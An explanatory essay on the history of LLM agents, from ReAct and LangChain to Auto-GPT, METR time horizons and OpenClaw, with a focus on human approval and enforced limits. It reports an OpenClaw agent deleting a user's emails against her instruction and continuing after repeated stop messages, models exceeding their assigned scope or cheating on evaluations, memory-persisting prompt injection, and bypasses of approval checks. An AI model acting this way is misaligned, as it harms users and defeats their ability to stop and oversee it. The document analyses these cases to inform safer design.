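The placebo result conflicts with an experiment in the 2022 paper. When Yao and colleagues limited PaLM's thoughts to restating the goal and the current subgoal, the success rate in its best trial fell from 71% to 53%. Claude Opus also did much worse with placebo thoughts, while GPT-4 did somewhat better. Models do not always act on what they have written. GPT-3.5-Instruct followed 40% of its thoughts with a command that the game rejected. Even in a successful shopping run from the 2022 paper, PaLM wrote a thought approving a pack of 6 when the user wanted 16, then selected the pack of 16.

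The critique makes a good case that ReAct prompting was fragile and generalised poorly from its examples, but it does not show that thoughts were useless. Their value seems to have depended on the model and the task.

### From prompts to training

Yao and colleagues found that prompting was a poor way to teach smaller models. On versions of PaLM with 8 and 62 billion parameters, ReAct was the worst of the four prompting methods they compared on HotpotQA. After they fine-tuned these models on 3,000 runs in which ReAct had reached the right answer, ReAct became the best method. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model did better than the 62-billion-parameter model did with any of the prompting methods.

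Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, divide the history of tool use into three overlapping stages. In 2022 and 2023, developers relied mainly on prompts like ReAct's. These were flexible, but they were long, which made them slow and costly to process, and the agents often failed on complicated tasks. Developers then fine-tuned models on recorded examples of tool use. This teaches a model to imitate the examples but gives it little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. Since about 2024, researchers have increasingly used reinforcement learning on tasks that involve real tool calls.

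Researchers still use ALFWorld and WebShop for this work. In *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), the ALFWorld template gives the model its task, its recent actions and observations, and the currently available commands, but no longer includes hand-written traces. In WebShop, the model receives a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. It attempts a task eight times, and training reinforces the choices made in the more successful attempts.

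Small models improve a great deal with reinforcement learning. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports success rates of 90.1% on ALFWorld and 71.5% on WebShop for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It lists 12.8% and 11.3% for the same model with ReAct prompting and no training. The researchers took those two lower figures from earlier reports and caution against treating them as a matched comparison. The same two figures appear in several papers between October 2025 and November 2026, so they probably come from one old measurement rather than repeated tests.

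Much larger models that were not trained for these tasks also score lower than the small specialist. *SAPO* (2026) lists GPT-4o at 48.0% on ALFWorld and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 60.3%. But the specialist was trained in the same simulated household where it was tested, so its score is little evidence of how it would do elsewhere.

Later agents were trained rather than shown worked examples, but they kept the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), the prompt requires the model to write out its reasoning before each action. *OffSeeker* (2026), a trained research agent that can search, open web pages and run code, explicitly follows the ReAct pattern, with separate markers around reasoning, tool calls and results. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM agents in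 terms of the same cycle.

### What people decided and what the model decided

The user's question or shopping request sets the goal. In these experiments, each request came from a dataset, so PaLM never worked on a task that someone needed done. The model could split the goal into smaller ones, but the design gave it no way to take up a new goal when the task was over.

ReAct is an LLM agent in a sense that MRKL's router was not, because the model chooses the next step. People still shaped that choice heavily. They decided which commands existed and wrote traces that showed how to use them and what to do when a search failed. If the critics are right, much of the skill in ALFWorld came from those traces. People shape a trained agent less directly. They choose the practice tasks and define success, and the model works out how to do the tasks.

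A run ends when the model issues the *finish* command or, in the shop, buys something. The harness can also end it after a set number of steps. Yao and colleagues set the limit at seven steps for HotpotQA and five for Fever, after finding that more steps did not improve the results. A limit is also useful for stopping a model that is repeating itself, since many of ReAct's failures involved loops.

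Each task starts with the same examples and an otherwise empty history, so nothing carries over from one run to the next. The fine-tuning experiment is a partial exception because successful runs became training data, but people selected the data and started the training.

No step needs a person once a run has begun. A person can edit the model's thoughts, but the system does not pause for this. Yao and colleagues could safely run it this way because they had removed the dangerous actions in advance. The model could read Wikipedia but not edit it, and its purchases were simulated. They warned that a model connected to less restricted environments might look up private information or take harmful actions. The software library LangChain soon offered ReAct as a ready-made prompt that developers could connect to tools they chose.

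## LangChain: the loop as software, with pauses for a person

Harrison Chase, a machine-learning engineer, released LangChain in October 2022 as a free Python library for building programs around language models. In *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*, Chase (2025) recalls a side project of perhaps 800 lines that collected patterns he had noticed in other people's experiments. According to Latent Space's interview with him, *The Point of LangChain* (2023), the first release contained programs for web browsing and arithmetic, and one for search that was similar to ReAct. Chase added agents in November. In *LangChain's Second Birthday*, Chase (2024) notes that the library's original tagline described it as a way to "connect LLMs to external sources of computation and data", without using the word "agent".

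### MRKL's tools in ReAct's loop

One early component, ZeroShotAgent, combined the two designs of 2022. LangChain's reference documentation describes it as the "Agent for the MRKL chain", and its type name was "zero-shot-react-description". "Zero-shot" means that the prompt contains no worked examples. "React" refers to the loop of thoughts and actions. "Description" means that the model chooses a tool by reading a short description of each one.

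MRKL's engineers had to retrain the router whenever they added an expert. With ZeroShotAgent, a developer supplies a function, its name and a sentence or two about what it does. LangChain's published source code rejects any tool without a description, because the model would have no other basis for deciding when to use it. The same file defines MRKLChain as a version of LangChain's general agent loop. Karpas and colleagues had left open how a MRKL system decides what to do after an expert responds, and LangChain resolved this by sending every result back to the model.

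The prompt also differs from ReAct's. Yao and colleagues showed PaLM up to six examples of the task, whereas ZeroShotAgent's prompt only describes the format to use. The format has labelled lines for a question, a thought, an action, an action input and an observation. The last four can repeat any number of times until the model writes a final answer.

Suppose a developer supplies a search tool and a calculator, and a user asks how many Moroccan dirhams 250 dollars will buy. The run could go like this:

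1. The harness builds a prompt from the names and descriptions of the two tools, the format instructions and the question. The prompt ends with the label "Thought:".
2. The model continues the text. It writes that it needs the exchange rate, gives "Search" as the action and "dollar to dirham rate" as the action input.
3. The harness stops the model as soon as it begins a line with "Observation". Without this cut-off, a model that continues text could go on to invent the search result.
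4. A parser, which is a small program that looks for a fixed pattern in text, extracts the name of the tool and the input.
5. The executor, the part of the harness that runs the loop, looks up the tool by name and runs it. It adds the result to the prompt as an observation, followed by a new "Thought:" label.
6. The model reads the rate and calls the calculator in the same way.
7. The model writes "Final Answer:" and the amount in dirhams. The parser recognises the label, and the run ends.

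The format is fragile because the harness has to extract a command from ordinary prose. LangChain's parser raises an error if the model leaves out the action or its input, or if the model proposes an action and then gives a final answer in the same output. By default the error ends the run, but a developer can have it sent back to the model as an observation so that the model can try again.

A well-formed request for a tool that doesn't exist gets a milder response, in which the executor lists the real tools and lets the model continue. This can lead to an endless loop. LangChain's *Max Iterations* demonstrates this with a prompt designed to trap the model. The prompt states that a tool called Jester works only after three attempts and that anyone who denies it exists is lying. The model requested Jester, was told it was not a valid tool, and requested it again. The run ended only because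 the developer had set a limit of two steps.

By default, LangChain's executor limited a run to 15 steps but set no time limit. When a run reached the step limit, the executor returned a fixed message saying that the agent had stopped. A developer could instead have it query the model one last time for an answer based on the steps so far. A developer could also mark a tool so that its output went directly to the user and ended the run. A calculator marked this way worked like the one in MRKL.

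The executor ran each tool as soon as the parser had read its name, with no built-in approval step. Yao and colleagues had kept PaLM safe by choosing harmless tools for it, but with LangChain, anyone who installed the library could choose the tools. The missing approval step hardly matters when the tool is a calculator, but the same few lines of code could connect a model to a company's database or someone's email account.

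### What replaced it

Developers began to complain about LangChain in the summer of 2023. Some reported ordinary faults, such as outdated documentation, but Chase found it harder to address the complaint that the ready-made components that made it easy to start also made it difficult to change how an agent worked. In early 2024 the company released LangGraph, a second library in which developers themselves define the possible steps and the routes between them.

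In Sequoia Capital's *LangChain’s Harrison Chase on Building the Orchestration Layer for AI Agents*, a 2024 interview, Chase said that businesses usually wanted an agent to follow particular rules, and that agents with few constraints often went "off the rails". A custom design moves some of the planning from the model to the person who builds the system. Chase doubted that good enough models would make a simple loop the best approach, since a step that must always follow another is cheaper and more reliable in ordinary code.

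LangChain deprecated ZeroShotAgent in version 0.1.0 and scheduled its removal for version 1.0. LangChain recommended create_react_agent, a LangGraph function, until version 1.0 replaced it with create_agent in October 2025. Parts of the old code, including the MRKL parser, remain in a separate package for programs that still depend on them.

In *LangChain and LangGraph Agent Frameworks Reach v1.0 Milestones*, Runkle describes the new function's loop. It is the same as the 2022 loop, but without the labelled lines. Models now produce tool calls in a structured form, so the harness no longer has to search their prose for a command.

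The simple loop did better than Chase had expected. By October 2025 he was calling it "synonymous" with agents, and the new version of LangChain centred on it. His doubts still shaped the company's advice. Runkle recommends LangGraph for systems that mix fixed steps with steps chosen by a model, and for sensitive work that needs more oversight.

### Six levels of control

Chase's 2024 LangChain post *What is an agent?* defines an agent as a system that "uses an LLM to decide the control flow of an application". The definition excludes workflows but does not require a loop.

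Chase had already sorted such systems into six levels in a talk, written up as *Building Context-Aware Reasoning Applications with LangChain and LangSmith* (Chase, 2023). The levels depend on who decides the output of each step, which step comes next, and which steps are available. In the table, "code" means a programmer made the decision in advance.

| Level | Output of a step | Next step | Available steps | Example |
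|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | Code | Code | A payroll program |
| Single model call | Model | Code | Code | A simple chatbot |
| Chain | Model | Code | Code | One call writes a search query, and a later call writes the answer |
| Router | Model | Model, without a loop | Code | The model picks a prompt for mathematics or one for essays |
| State machine | Model | Model, in a loop | Code | The model searches until it has enough to answer |
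| Autonomous agent | Model | Model | Model | The model writes new tools and uses them later |

Chase (2024), in *What is a "cognitive architecture"?*, draws the main distinction between chains and routers. In a chain or a simpler system, the programmer knows every step before the program starts. A router makes the steps unpredictable, and a loop also makes the number of steps unpredictable, since the system could in theory call the model indefinitely.

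At the highest level, the system can change its own tools, prompts or code. Chase's example is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. It writes small programs for skills it has worked out, saves them and reuses them in later tasks. This lets the agent do more over time without any change to the underlying model.

MRKL's router belongs at the fourth level if it chooses one expert and stops. ZeroShotAgent falls between the top two levels, state machine and autonomous agent. A developer fixed its list of tools, as in a state machine, but the model could call them in any order, which a state machine usually doesn't allow. This may be why Chase, in the Sequoia Capital interview, described the old executor as basically an autonomous agent even though it rejected any tool not on its list.

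Coding agents are also hard to classify. Codex has a fixed list of tools, but one of them runs shell commands, which let the model write and run new programs. The programmer decides which steps are available if the shell counts as a single step, but the model does if everything the shell can do counts separately.

In 2024 Chase admitted that his definition was imperfect. A system in which a model picks between two paths meets the definition, yet few people would call it an agent. He adopted the AI researcher Andrew Ng's suggestion to ask how "agentic" a system is instead of arguing over which systems qualify as agents. Chase compared these degrees to the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars.

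Ou (2026) rewrote the post for the company in July 2026 as *What is an AI agent?*. Ou kept the definition almost word for word but dropped the admission that it is imperfect. Ou also draws a firmer line, counting a system as an agent once the model chooses the next step, and sets out the three questions in the text. Ou keeps the comparison with cars but concedes that the AI industry, unlike the car industry, has not agreed on a scale.

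The new version is less consistent than the old one. Ou puts "a simple LLM router", which has no loop, at the low end of the range of agents, then writes that an agent is a model running in a loop and that a loop is one of four components of any agent. Ou uses both meanings without mentioning the mismatch between the technical definition and what people expect, which Chase had acknowledged. Other companies and researchers define agents differently, and many of them require the loop.

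The two posts also differ in their advice. Chase argued that the more agentic a system is, the more it needs special software for building, testing and monitoring it. LangChain sells such software, so this conclusion suited the company. Ou also recommends the company's products but spends more time on when to avoid agents. Ou writes that a workflow or a single model call does better on simpler tasks, and that a team should use an agent only when nobody can fix the order of steps beforehand. In a McKinsey survey from November 2025 that Ou cites, 62% of respondents were experimenting with agents, but no more than 10% had scaled them up in any one business function.

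None of the three questions covers whether a person can refuse a step. If the model chooses the steps, an agent is at the same level whether it waits for permission before every email or never waits. Ou treats approval as a separate control and recommends it for sensitive or irreversible actions.

### How a run pauses for approval

An early approval example in LangChain's documentation printed each proposed tool call and waited for someone to type "yes" or "y". Any other reply counted as a refusal. The program required approval to send an email and even to count the emails from the past five days.

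Version 1.0 introduced a more selective method, which LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* documents. It uses middleware, code that a developer attaches to the agent loop. The developer writes a policy that lists tools by name and gives the decisions a reviewer may make about each. In one example, the agent can read data freely, while a reviewer can change a proposed file before the agent writes it but can only approve or reject a database command.

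For example, an agent might manage a user's calendar and email. The developer has listed the tool that sends email as needing review, and a reviewer can approve, edit or reject each message. The tool that reads the calendar needs no review. The user asks the agent to tell Sally that Thursday's meeting has moved to Friday.

1. *The model proposes a call.* After reading the calendar, the model outputs a tool call with Sally's address, a subject and the text of the message.
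2. *The middleware checks the policy.* It compares the name of the tool with the developer's list and finds that sending email requires a decision.
3. *The harness saves the run and pauses.* It stores the conversation and the pending call under an identifier, the thread ID. The developer's application then shows the reviewer the proposed email.
4. *The reviewer decides.* The reviewer might notice that the model has picked the wrong Sally from the address book, and correct the address.
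5. *The run resumes.* The application passes on the decision with the same thread ID. The harness reloads the saved run, sends the corrected email and gives the result to the model, which chooses what to do next.

The harness has saved the run, so the reviewer does not need to be at the computer when the model proposes the email. Runkle mentions approvals that take several days. The developer has to store the run somewhere permanent, such as a database. LangChain recommends keeping it in the program's working memory only for tests and prototypes.

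The reviewer's decision affects what the model reads next. If the reviewer approves, the email goes out as written and the model receives the tool's normal output. If the reviewer edits the call, the history still contains the model's original call with the wrong address. The harness therefore adds a note that a human reviewer deliberately replaced the call and that the model should not issue the original again. Even so, LangChain advises reviewers to make only small changes, because heavy edits may lead the model to reconsider its approach and run the tool several times.

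If the reviewer rejects the email, the harness does not send it. The run continues, and the model gets an error with any reason the reviewer typed. A reason such as "Ask Sally first whether Friday suits her" may lead the model to draft a different email, and the run would pause again for review. If the reviewer gives no reason, the model gets a standard instruction not to repeat the call unless the user asks for it.

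A fourth decision, "respond", is meant for tools that ask a person a question. For example, the model can call such a tool to find out which Sally the user means, and the person's reply becomes the tool's result. A reviewer should never use "respond" to block an email, because the model receives the reply as the output of a successful call and may then tell the user that Sally has been informed.

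When several calls need approval at once, the middleware by default collects them into one pause, and the application must return the decisions in the order of the calls. For new agents, LangChain now recommends a newer mode that gives each call its own pause and identifier. If the application sends several decisions together in this mode and one is invalid, the tools for the valid decisions may run while their requests still appear to be waiting. A reviewer who then answers those requests again could send the same email twice.

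### What the developer settles in advance

The reviewer sees only calls to tools that the developer listed in the policy, so a developer who adds a tool and forgets to list it has in effect approved every future use of it. The policy also applies to tools, not outcomes. If the calendar agent can also run shell commands without review, and the computer can send mail from the command line, the model can send an email that no one has seen.

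Developers can narrow the policy further with a rule about the contents of a call. One of LangChain's examples pauses the agent only when it tries to write a file outside a folder called "workspace". Such rules spare the reviewer many trivial requests, but developers have to write them before they know what the agent will propose. The example rule checks only how the file's path begins, so a path that starts in the permitted folder and then uses ".." to leave it would pass.

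The harness checks the rule again when the run resumes, and the result must be the same as before. If the rule no longer requires a pause, the tool runs and the harness ignores the reviewer's decision, even a rejection. For example, a developer might require approval for emails sent outside office hours. If a reviewer rejected a late-night email during office hours the next morning, the agent would send it anyway.

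A pause also guarantees only that someone answered, and how well people judge such requests is a separate question.

The user supplies the goal, and the developer's standing instructions shape how the agent pursues it. The model chooses the next step from the tools the developer has provided, except in parts of a LangGraph system where the developer has fixed the order. A run ends when the model gives a final answer. In the old executor, it could also end at the step limit or when a tool sent its output directly to the user. A pause for approval only suspends the run, and an unanswered request stays pending.

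ZeroShotAgent began each run with an empty record of steps. A current agent can use the thread ID to reload its history and continue a conversation after an interruption. Ou recommends that teams collect reviewers' approvals, edits and cancellations and use them to test the next version of the agent. A correction to one email may then affect how the agent writes others, but only if the developers change the agent in response.

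ZeroShotAgent ran every step without a person unless the developer built a check into a tool or wrote extra code around the loop. The library's create_agent makes approval easy to add, and the developer can require a person's approval for all tool calls, some or none. Two agents built with the same model and tools can therefore differ completely in what they do without approval.

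## Auto-GPT (2023) and OpenClaw (2026): agents run without step-by-step approval

LangChain left developers to decide whether an agent should pause for a person. Auto-GPT and OpenClaw are finished programs, so whoever installs them makes that decision. Both are open source and attracted a lot of interest because they offered to carry out a whole task without someone approving each step. In 2023 the language models were too unreliable for this. By 2026 they could complete much longer tasks, but people had also connected agents to their own email, files and messaging accounts, where a mistake could do real damage.

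### Auto-GPT's cycle

Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT in March 2023, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4. Auto-GPT asked for permission before every command unless the user turned this off, although the project's page, *Auto GPT*, presented it as one of the first examples of GPT-4 "running fully autonomously".

Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, describe agents of this type as receiving only high-level goals at the start, with no step-by-step guidance afterwards. In their tests the goal was often a shopping request, such as one for a folding storage box in faux leather with given dimensions. In ordinary use, a run with that goal would go like this:

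1. The harness sends GPT-4 the goal, a list of commands it may use and material stored from earlier steps.
2. GPT-4 writes its thoughts, its reasoning, a plan and a criticism of its own work. It then names one command, such as a product search.
3. The harness shows the command to the user and waits.
4. If the user agrees, the harness runs the command and stores the result.
5. GPT-4 reads the result, revises its plan if necessary and names the next command.

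This is ReAct's loop with a longer thought. The written criticism was new, but the same model wrote it in the same reply as the plan, so it was not an independent check.

According to the instructions published with Auto-GPT, the user had three choices at step 3. Typing "n" ended the program, and typing "y" authorised one command. Typing "y -5" authorised the next five, most of which the model had not yet written.

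Continuous mode removed step 3. AutoGPT's user guide advises against using it, warning that the program may "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize". Even in this mode, the user can cap the number of cycles in advance or stop the program from the keyboard, and the harness keeps the agent's file access inside one folder unless the user changes that setting.

### How well it worked

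Yang and colleagues tested Auto-GPT on the first 50 shopping requests in WebShop and on the 134 ALFWorld household games that Yao and colleagues had used to test ReAct. They compared it with systems trained to imitate people or expert runs. The figures are percentages of tasks completed successfully.

| System | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-GPT with GPT-4 | 24 | 48.5 |
| Auto-GPT with Claude (2023) | 14 | 8.2 |
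| Auto-GPT with GPT-3.5 | 12 | 7.5 |
| Auto-GPT with Vicuna, an open model | 0 | 0 |
| Trained imitation system | 22.7 | 30.6 |

Auto-GPT depended heavily on the model inside it. Even GPT-4's lead in the shop was less than one purchase out of 50. GPT-4 bought something in 68% of the tasks, and about a third of those purchases were right. If real money had been involved, the wrong purchases would have been a good reason to keep the approval step.

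The agent also needed more help than its reputation suggested. It did poorly when the prompt only described the tools, so Yang and colleagues added one to three examples of how to use them. GPT-4's score in the shop rose to 32% when the trained system suggested five possible actions at each step, but this was only four more purchases out of 50 requests.

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) set a harder test of 466 questions that people find simple but tedious, such as how many patients had enrolled in a particular clinical trial according to a US government website. People answered 92% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4 answered 15% correctly using plugins, tools that a person selected for each question.

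Auto-GPT selected its own tools and did worse. *Eliza* (2025), which presents a later agent framework, lists Auto-GPT's score as 15% on the easiest questions, compared with 10% for GPT-4 without tools. On the middle level, which typically took people five to ten steps and a combination of tools, Auto-GPT scored 0.6% and GPT-4 without tools 1.9%. Neither answered any of the hardest questions. Mialon and colleagues called Auto-GPT slow and its results disappointing, but suspected that this was partly due to the way it queried GPT-4.

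*AutoGen* (2023), which introduced a rival framework, reports that it was hard to make Auto-GPT follow the rules of a set of browser tasks. Public enthusiasm for Auto-GPT faded quickly. Sequoia Capital's *"Goldilocks" Agents and the Power of Custom Cognitive Architectures*, based on an interview with LangChain's founder, concludes that Auto-GPT was too general and unconstrained "to do useful things reliably".

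### The arithmetic of long runs

A common explanation for such failures is that small errors compound. Suppose that an agent completes each step correctly with probability *p*, that a task takes *n* steps, and that a single mistake ruins it. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is

P = pⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has about a 90% chance of completing 10 steps without an error. Over 100 steps, the chance is about 37%, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. To have a 90% chance over 100 steps, it would need to get about 99.9% of them right. By this calculation, an agent that errs a tenth as often can complete about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success.

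Approval at every step can interrupt the multiplication, provided that the person notices the mistake. Continuous mode left that job entirely to GPT-4.

The formula is too pessimistic if the agent can repair its own mistakes. Let *e* be the chance of an error at each step and *r* the chance that the agent notices the error and undoes it. Then

P = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

With a 1% error rate per step, an agent that repairs half its errors completes a 100-step task about 61% of the time, and one that repairs nine in ten completes it about 90% of the time. Repairs also take extra steps, which the formula ignores. Mialon and colleagues saw GPT-4 with plugins sometimes backtrack or reword a search after a poor result.

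An agent can repair a mistake only if it gets a sign that something went wrong and the action is reversible. A failed search meets both conditions. A program that computes the wrong total without an error message gives no such sign, and a permanently deleted file can't be restored.

The formula can also be too optimistic because it assumes that steps are independent. An agent that writes a false statement into its memory will read it again at every later step, and ReAct's repeated commands show how one mistake can lead directly to another.

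### METR's time horizon

Step counts are hard to compare because one agent may do in a single command what another does in ten. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they take people. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people need for tasks that the model is predicted to complete with a 50% success rate. The 80% horizon uses an 80% success rate.

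METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, and times them on well-defined tasks. For some tasks it relies on estimates instead. An agent then attempts each task six times, and software scores the results. METR fits a curve to these results, which one can write as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the human working time, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half. The smaller β is, the further apart the 50% and 80% horizons are.

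A horizon of two hours describes a task's difficulty by the time a person would need to do it. It does not mean that an agent can safely run alone for two hours, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The person used for comparison is someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an experienced employee would often need less time.

On this scale GPT-4, the model behind Auto-GPT, has a 50% horizon of about four minutes. METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. In February it estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 14 hours 30 minutes for 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80%. METR corrected an error in its calculations on March 3. Two days later Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence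 interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the test had few very long tasks and that the model could already do most of them.

The gap between the two horizons matters for unattended work. On a job that would take a person 12 hours, the model fails about half the time, so someone has to check every result. On a job of about an hour, one run in five still fails. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, which would be shorter still and would take many more tasks to measure.

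The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is also wider than the compounding model predicts. If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal error, the 80% horizon would be about 32% of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32). In the February figures for Claude Opus 4.6, it is 7%. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's 80% figure as 25 minutes, which is 18% of the 50% horizon.

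METR's breakdown of GPT-5's results suggests why. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Independent errors would have produced mixed results on nearly all of them. Some tasks suit a model better than others, and length is only a rough guide to which ones. A user can therefore learn from experience which jobs an agent handles well, as long as the next job is of the same kind.

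Fithian (2026) gives another reason for caution in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. He reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes hardly differed in difficulty for the models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

More recent models are too capable for the test to measure well, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, METR (2026) reported that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's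 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when models had to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

Whether the horizons apply to everyday work is disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used general benchmark scores to estimate that the best model in September 2026 would have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. He calculates that this is 133 times the horizon of about 12 minutes implied by OpenAI's data on its own research work. Estimates for the same model differed by a factor of 33. His benchmark figures are extrapolations, and he acknowledges the objection that some real requests may be impossible.

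Still, there is independent evidence of a gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, including the two strongest public models, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### OpenClaw: an agent that stays on

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian software developer, released Clawdbot as a weekend project in November 2025. Anthropic objected that the name was too close to Claude, so he renamed the program Moltbot and then, a few days later, OpenClaw, on January 29, 2026. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a classification of agent platforms with OpenClaw as its main case, reports that 60,000 people starred the project on the code-sharing site GitHub within four days. By March it had more stars than any other software project there.

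Li and colleagues classify OpenClaw as a daemon, a program that keeps running in the background. It usually runs on the user's own computer and connects to WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord or Slack, so the user can send it a task from a phone. The daemon passes the message to a language model from Anthropic, OpenAI or another supplier. The model then works through an ordinary agent loop, with access to shell commands, files and websites. Users can add "skills" (packages of instructions and tools) from a public marketplace.

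Two plain text files give the agent a lasting memory. SOUL.md describes its personality and how it should behave, and MEMORY.md stores what it has learned. The harness loads both files into the prompt at startup. The prompt also includes as much of the recent conversation as the context window can hold.

The daemon can also act when no message has arrived. A feature called the heartbeat runs the model at regular intervals to check whether anything needs attention. Users can schedule jobs too, such as having the agent send them a summary of new email every morning.

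OpenClaw's tools run with all the rights of the user's account, and by default there is no limit on the number of steps. The harness asks for approval before certain actions, such as shell commands and file deletions, but the user can choose "allow always" for a type of action. Li and colleagues cite a Microsoft security assessment as finding that most users do this for convenience. They therefore describe OpenClaw as designed for guided work with approvals but mostly used without approving individual actions.

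Persistent memory adds a further danger. An agent that reads web pages and incoming email will sometimes read text written by an attacker, and the model cannot reliably tell such text from its user's instructions. If the text gets the model to write the attacker's instruction into MEMORY.md or SOUL.md, the program loads that instruction again every time it restarts.

### OpenClaw and the older definitions

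Like Franklin and Graesser's payroll program, Auto-GPT largely fails the test of temporal continuity. It could save its state at the end of a run, but it then did nothing until the user resumed it. Continuous mode could make a run very long, but the agent still existed only for the task it had started with.

OpenClaw meets the test much more clearly. Its daemon keeps running after it finishes a task, receives messages at any hour and wakes itself on a schedule. But the harness and its stored files provide this continuity, not the language model.

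Scheduled wake-ups also bring OpenClaw closer to what Wooldridge and Jennings meant by pro-activeness. An OpenClaw agent that checks email every morning could look up travel options without being asked, as their imagined assistant did. Auto-GPT could break a goal into parts, but it would not notice anything new after finishing the goal. OpenClaw is also more reactive, because events in the user's accounts can reach it while it runs, and its messaging channels give it a basic form of social ability.

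It is less clear that OpenClaw pursues an agenda of its own, because the user writes the instructions it follows when it wakes, even if they were written long ago and forgotten. But Franklin and Graesser accepted goals that someone else had designed, and by that standard both Auto-GPT and OpenClaw pursue their own agendas.

### The deleted email

In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her email. According to her post, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to".

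The agent began deleting messages anyway. Screenshots show Yue asking at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, then telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03. It kept issuing commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue could not stop it from her phone and ran to the Mac mini it was running on. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she stopped the agent by killing the processes on that computer. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that it deleted hundreds of emails.

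Yue attributed the deletions to compaction, the shortening of a long history, which Codex's harness also does. The agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was far larger, and she wrote that compaction had dropped her original instruction.

Her explanation is plausible because it accounts for the difference between the two inboxes and because compaction can lose details in this way, but it is her own diagnosis. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, a summary of TechCrunch's report, says Yue "believes" this is what happened, while Windows Central presents the lost instruction as fact. Confirming it would require the shortened history that the model received.

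Compaction could have removed the instruction to wait, but it does not explain why the deletions continued after Yue sent messages telling the agent to stop. The harness may have held those messages until the current work was done, since Li and colleagues describe OpenClaw as a single loop that handles steps in sequence. A command containing its own loop could also have kept running the deletions while the model was idle. Or the model may have read the messages and continued anyway. Each possibility would need a different fix, and the screenshots don't show which one occurred.

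Another developer asked Yue whether she had been testing the agent's safeguards or had made a rookie mistake, and she replied, "Rookie mistake tbh," according to PoweredbyAI's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok*, a repost of the TechCrunch article. She had come to trust the agent after using it on a test inbox, but that inbox apparently never filled the context window, so it didn't test whether the instruction would survive compaction.

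### Asking a model to wait, and making it wait

Yue's instruction was text in a prompt, so it worked only as long as the text stayed there and the model acted on it. With Auto-GPT's default authorisation request, the harness enforces the limit by not running the command until the user presses a key, even if the model has lost every instruction it received.

Software could have enforced Yue's rule in several ways. The harness could have held every deletion until she approved it, or had the agent move messages to a folder from which she could recover them. The simplest way would have been an email connection with permission to read messages but not delete them, so that the mail server would have rejected any delete command from the model.

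The distinction between an instruction and an enforced limit also applies to stopping an agent. Pressing the interrupt keys in Auto-GPT ends the program, whatever the model would have done next. A "stop" sent as a chat message is an instruction if the harness only adds it to the prompt, but an enforced limit if the harness detects the word and ends the run itself, including any command still in progress.

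Better models follow the limits they are given more reliably. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model will exceed its assigned scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when OpenAI had switched off the safeguards used in its products, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. This is a large improvement on one cause of failure, but it does not help when an instruction has disappeared from the prompt, because a model can follow only the instructions it receives.

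Enforced limits can also fail. Li and colleagues describe several ways around OpenClaw's approval system. In one, "allow always" applied to an outer command that could contain another, so an attacker could get approval for a harmless combination and later replace the inner command. In others, the command shown on the screen differed from the one that ran. These are ordinary software bugs that developers can find and fix, whereas nobody can prove from a prompt that a model will obey it.

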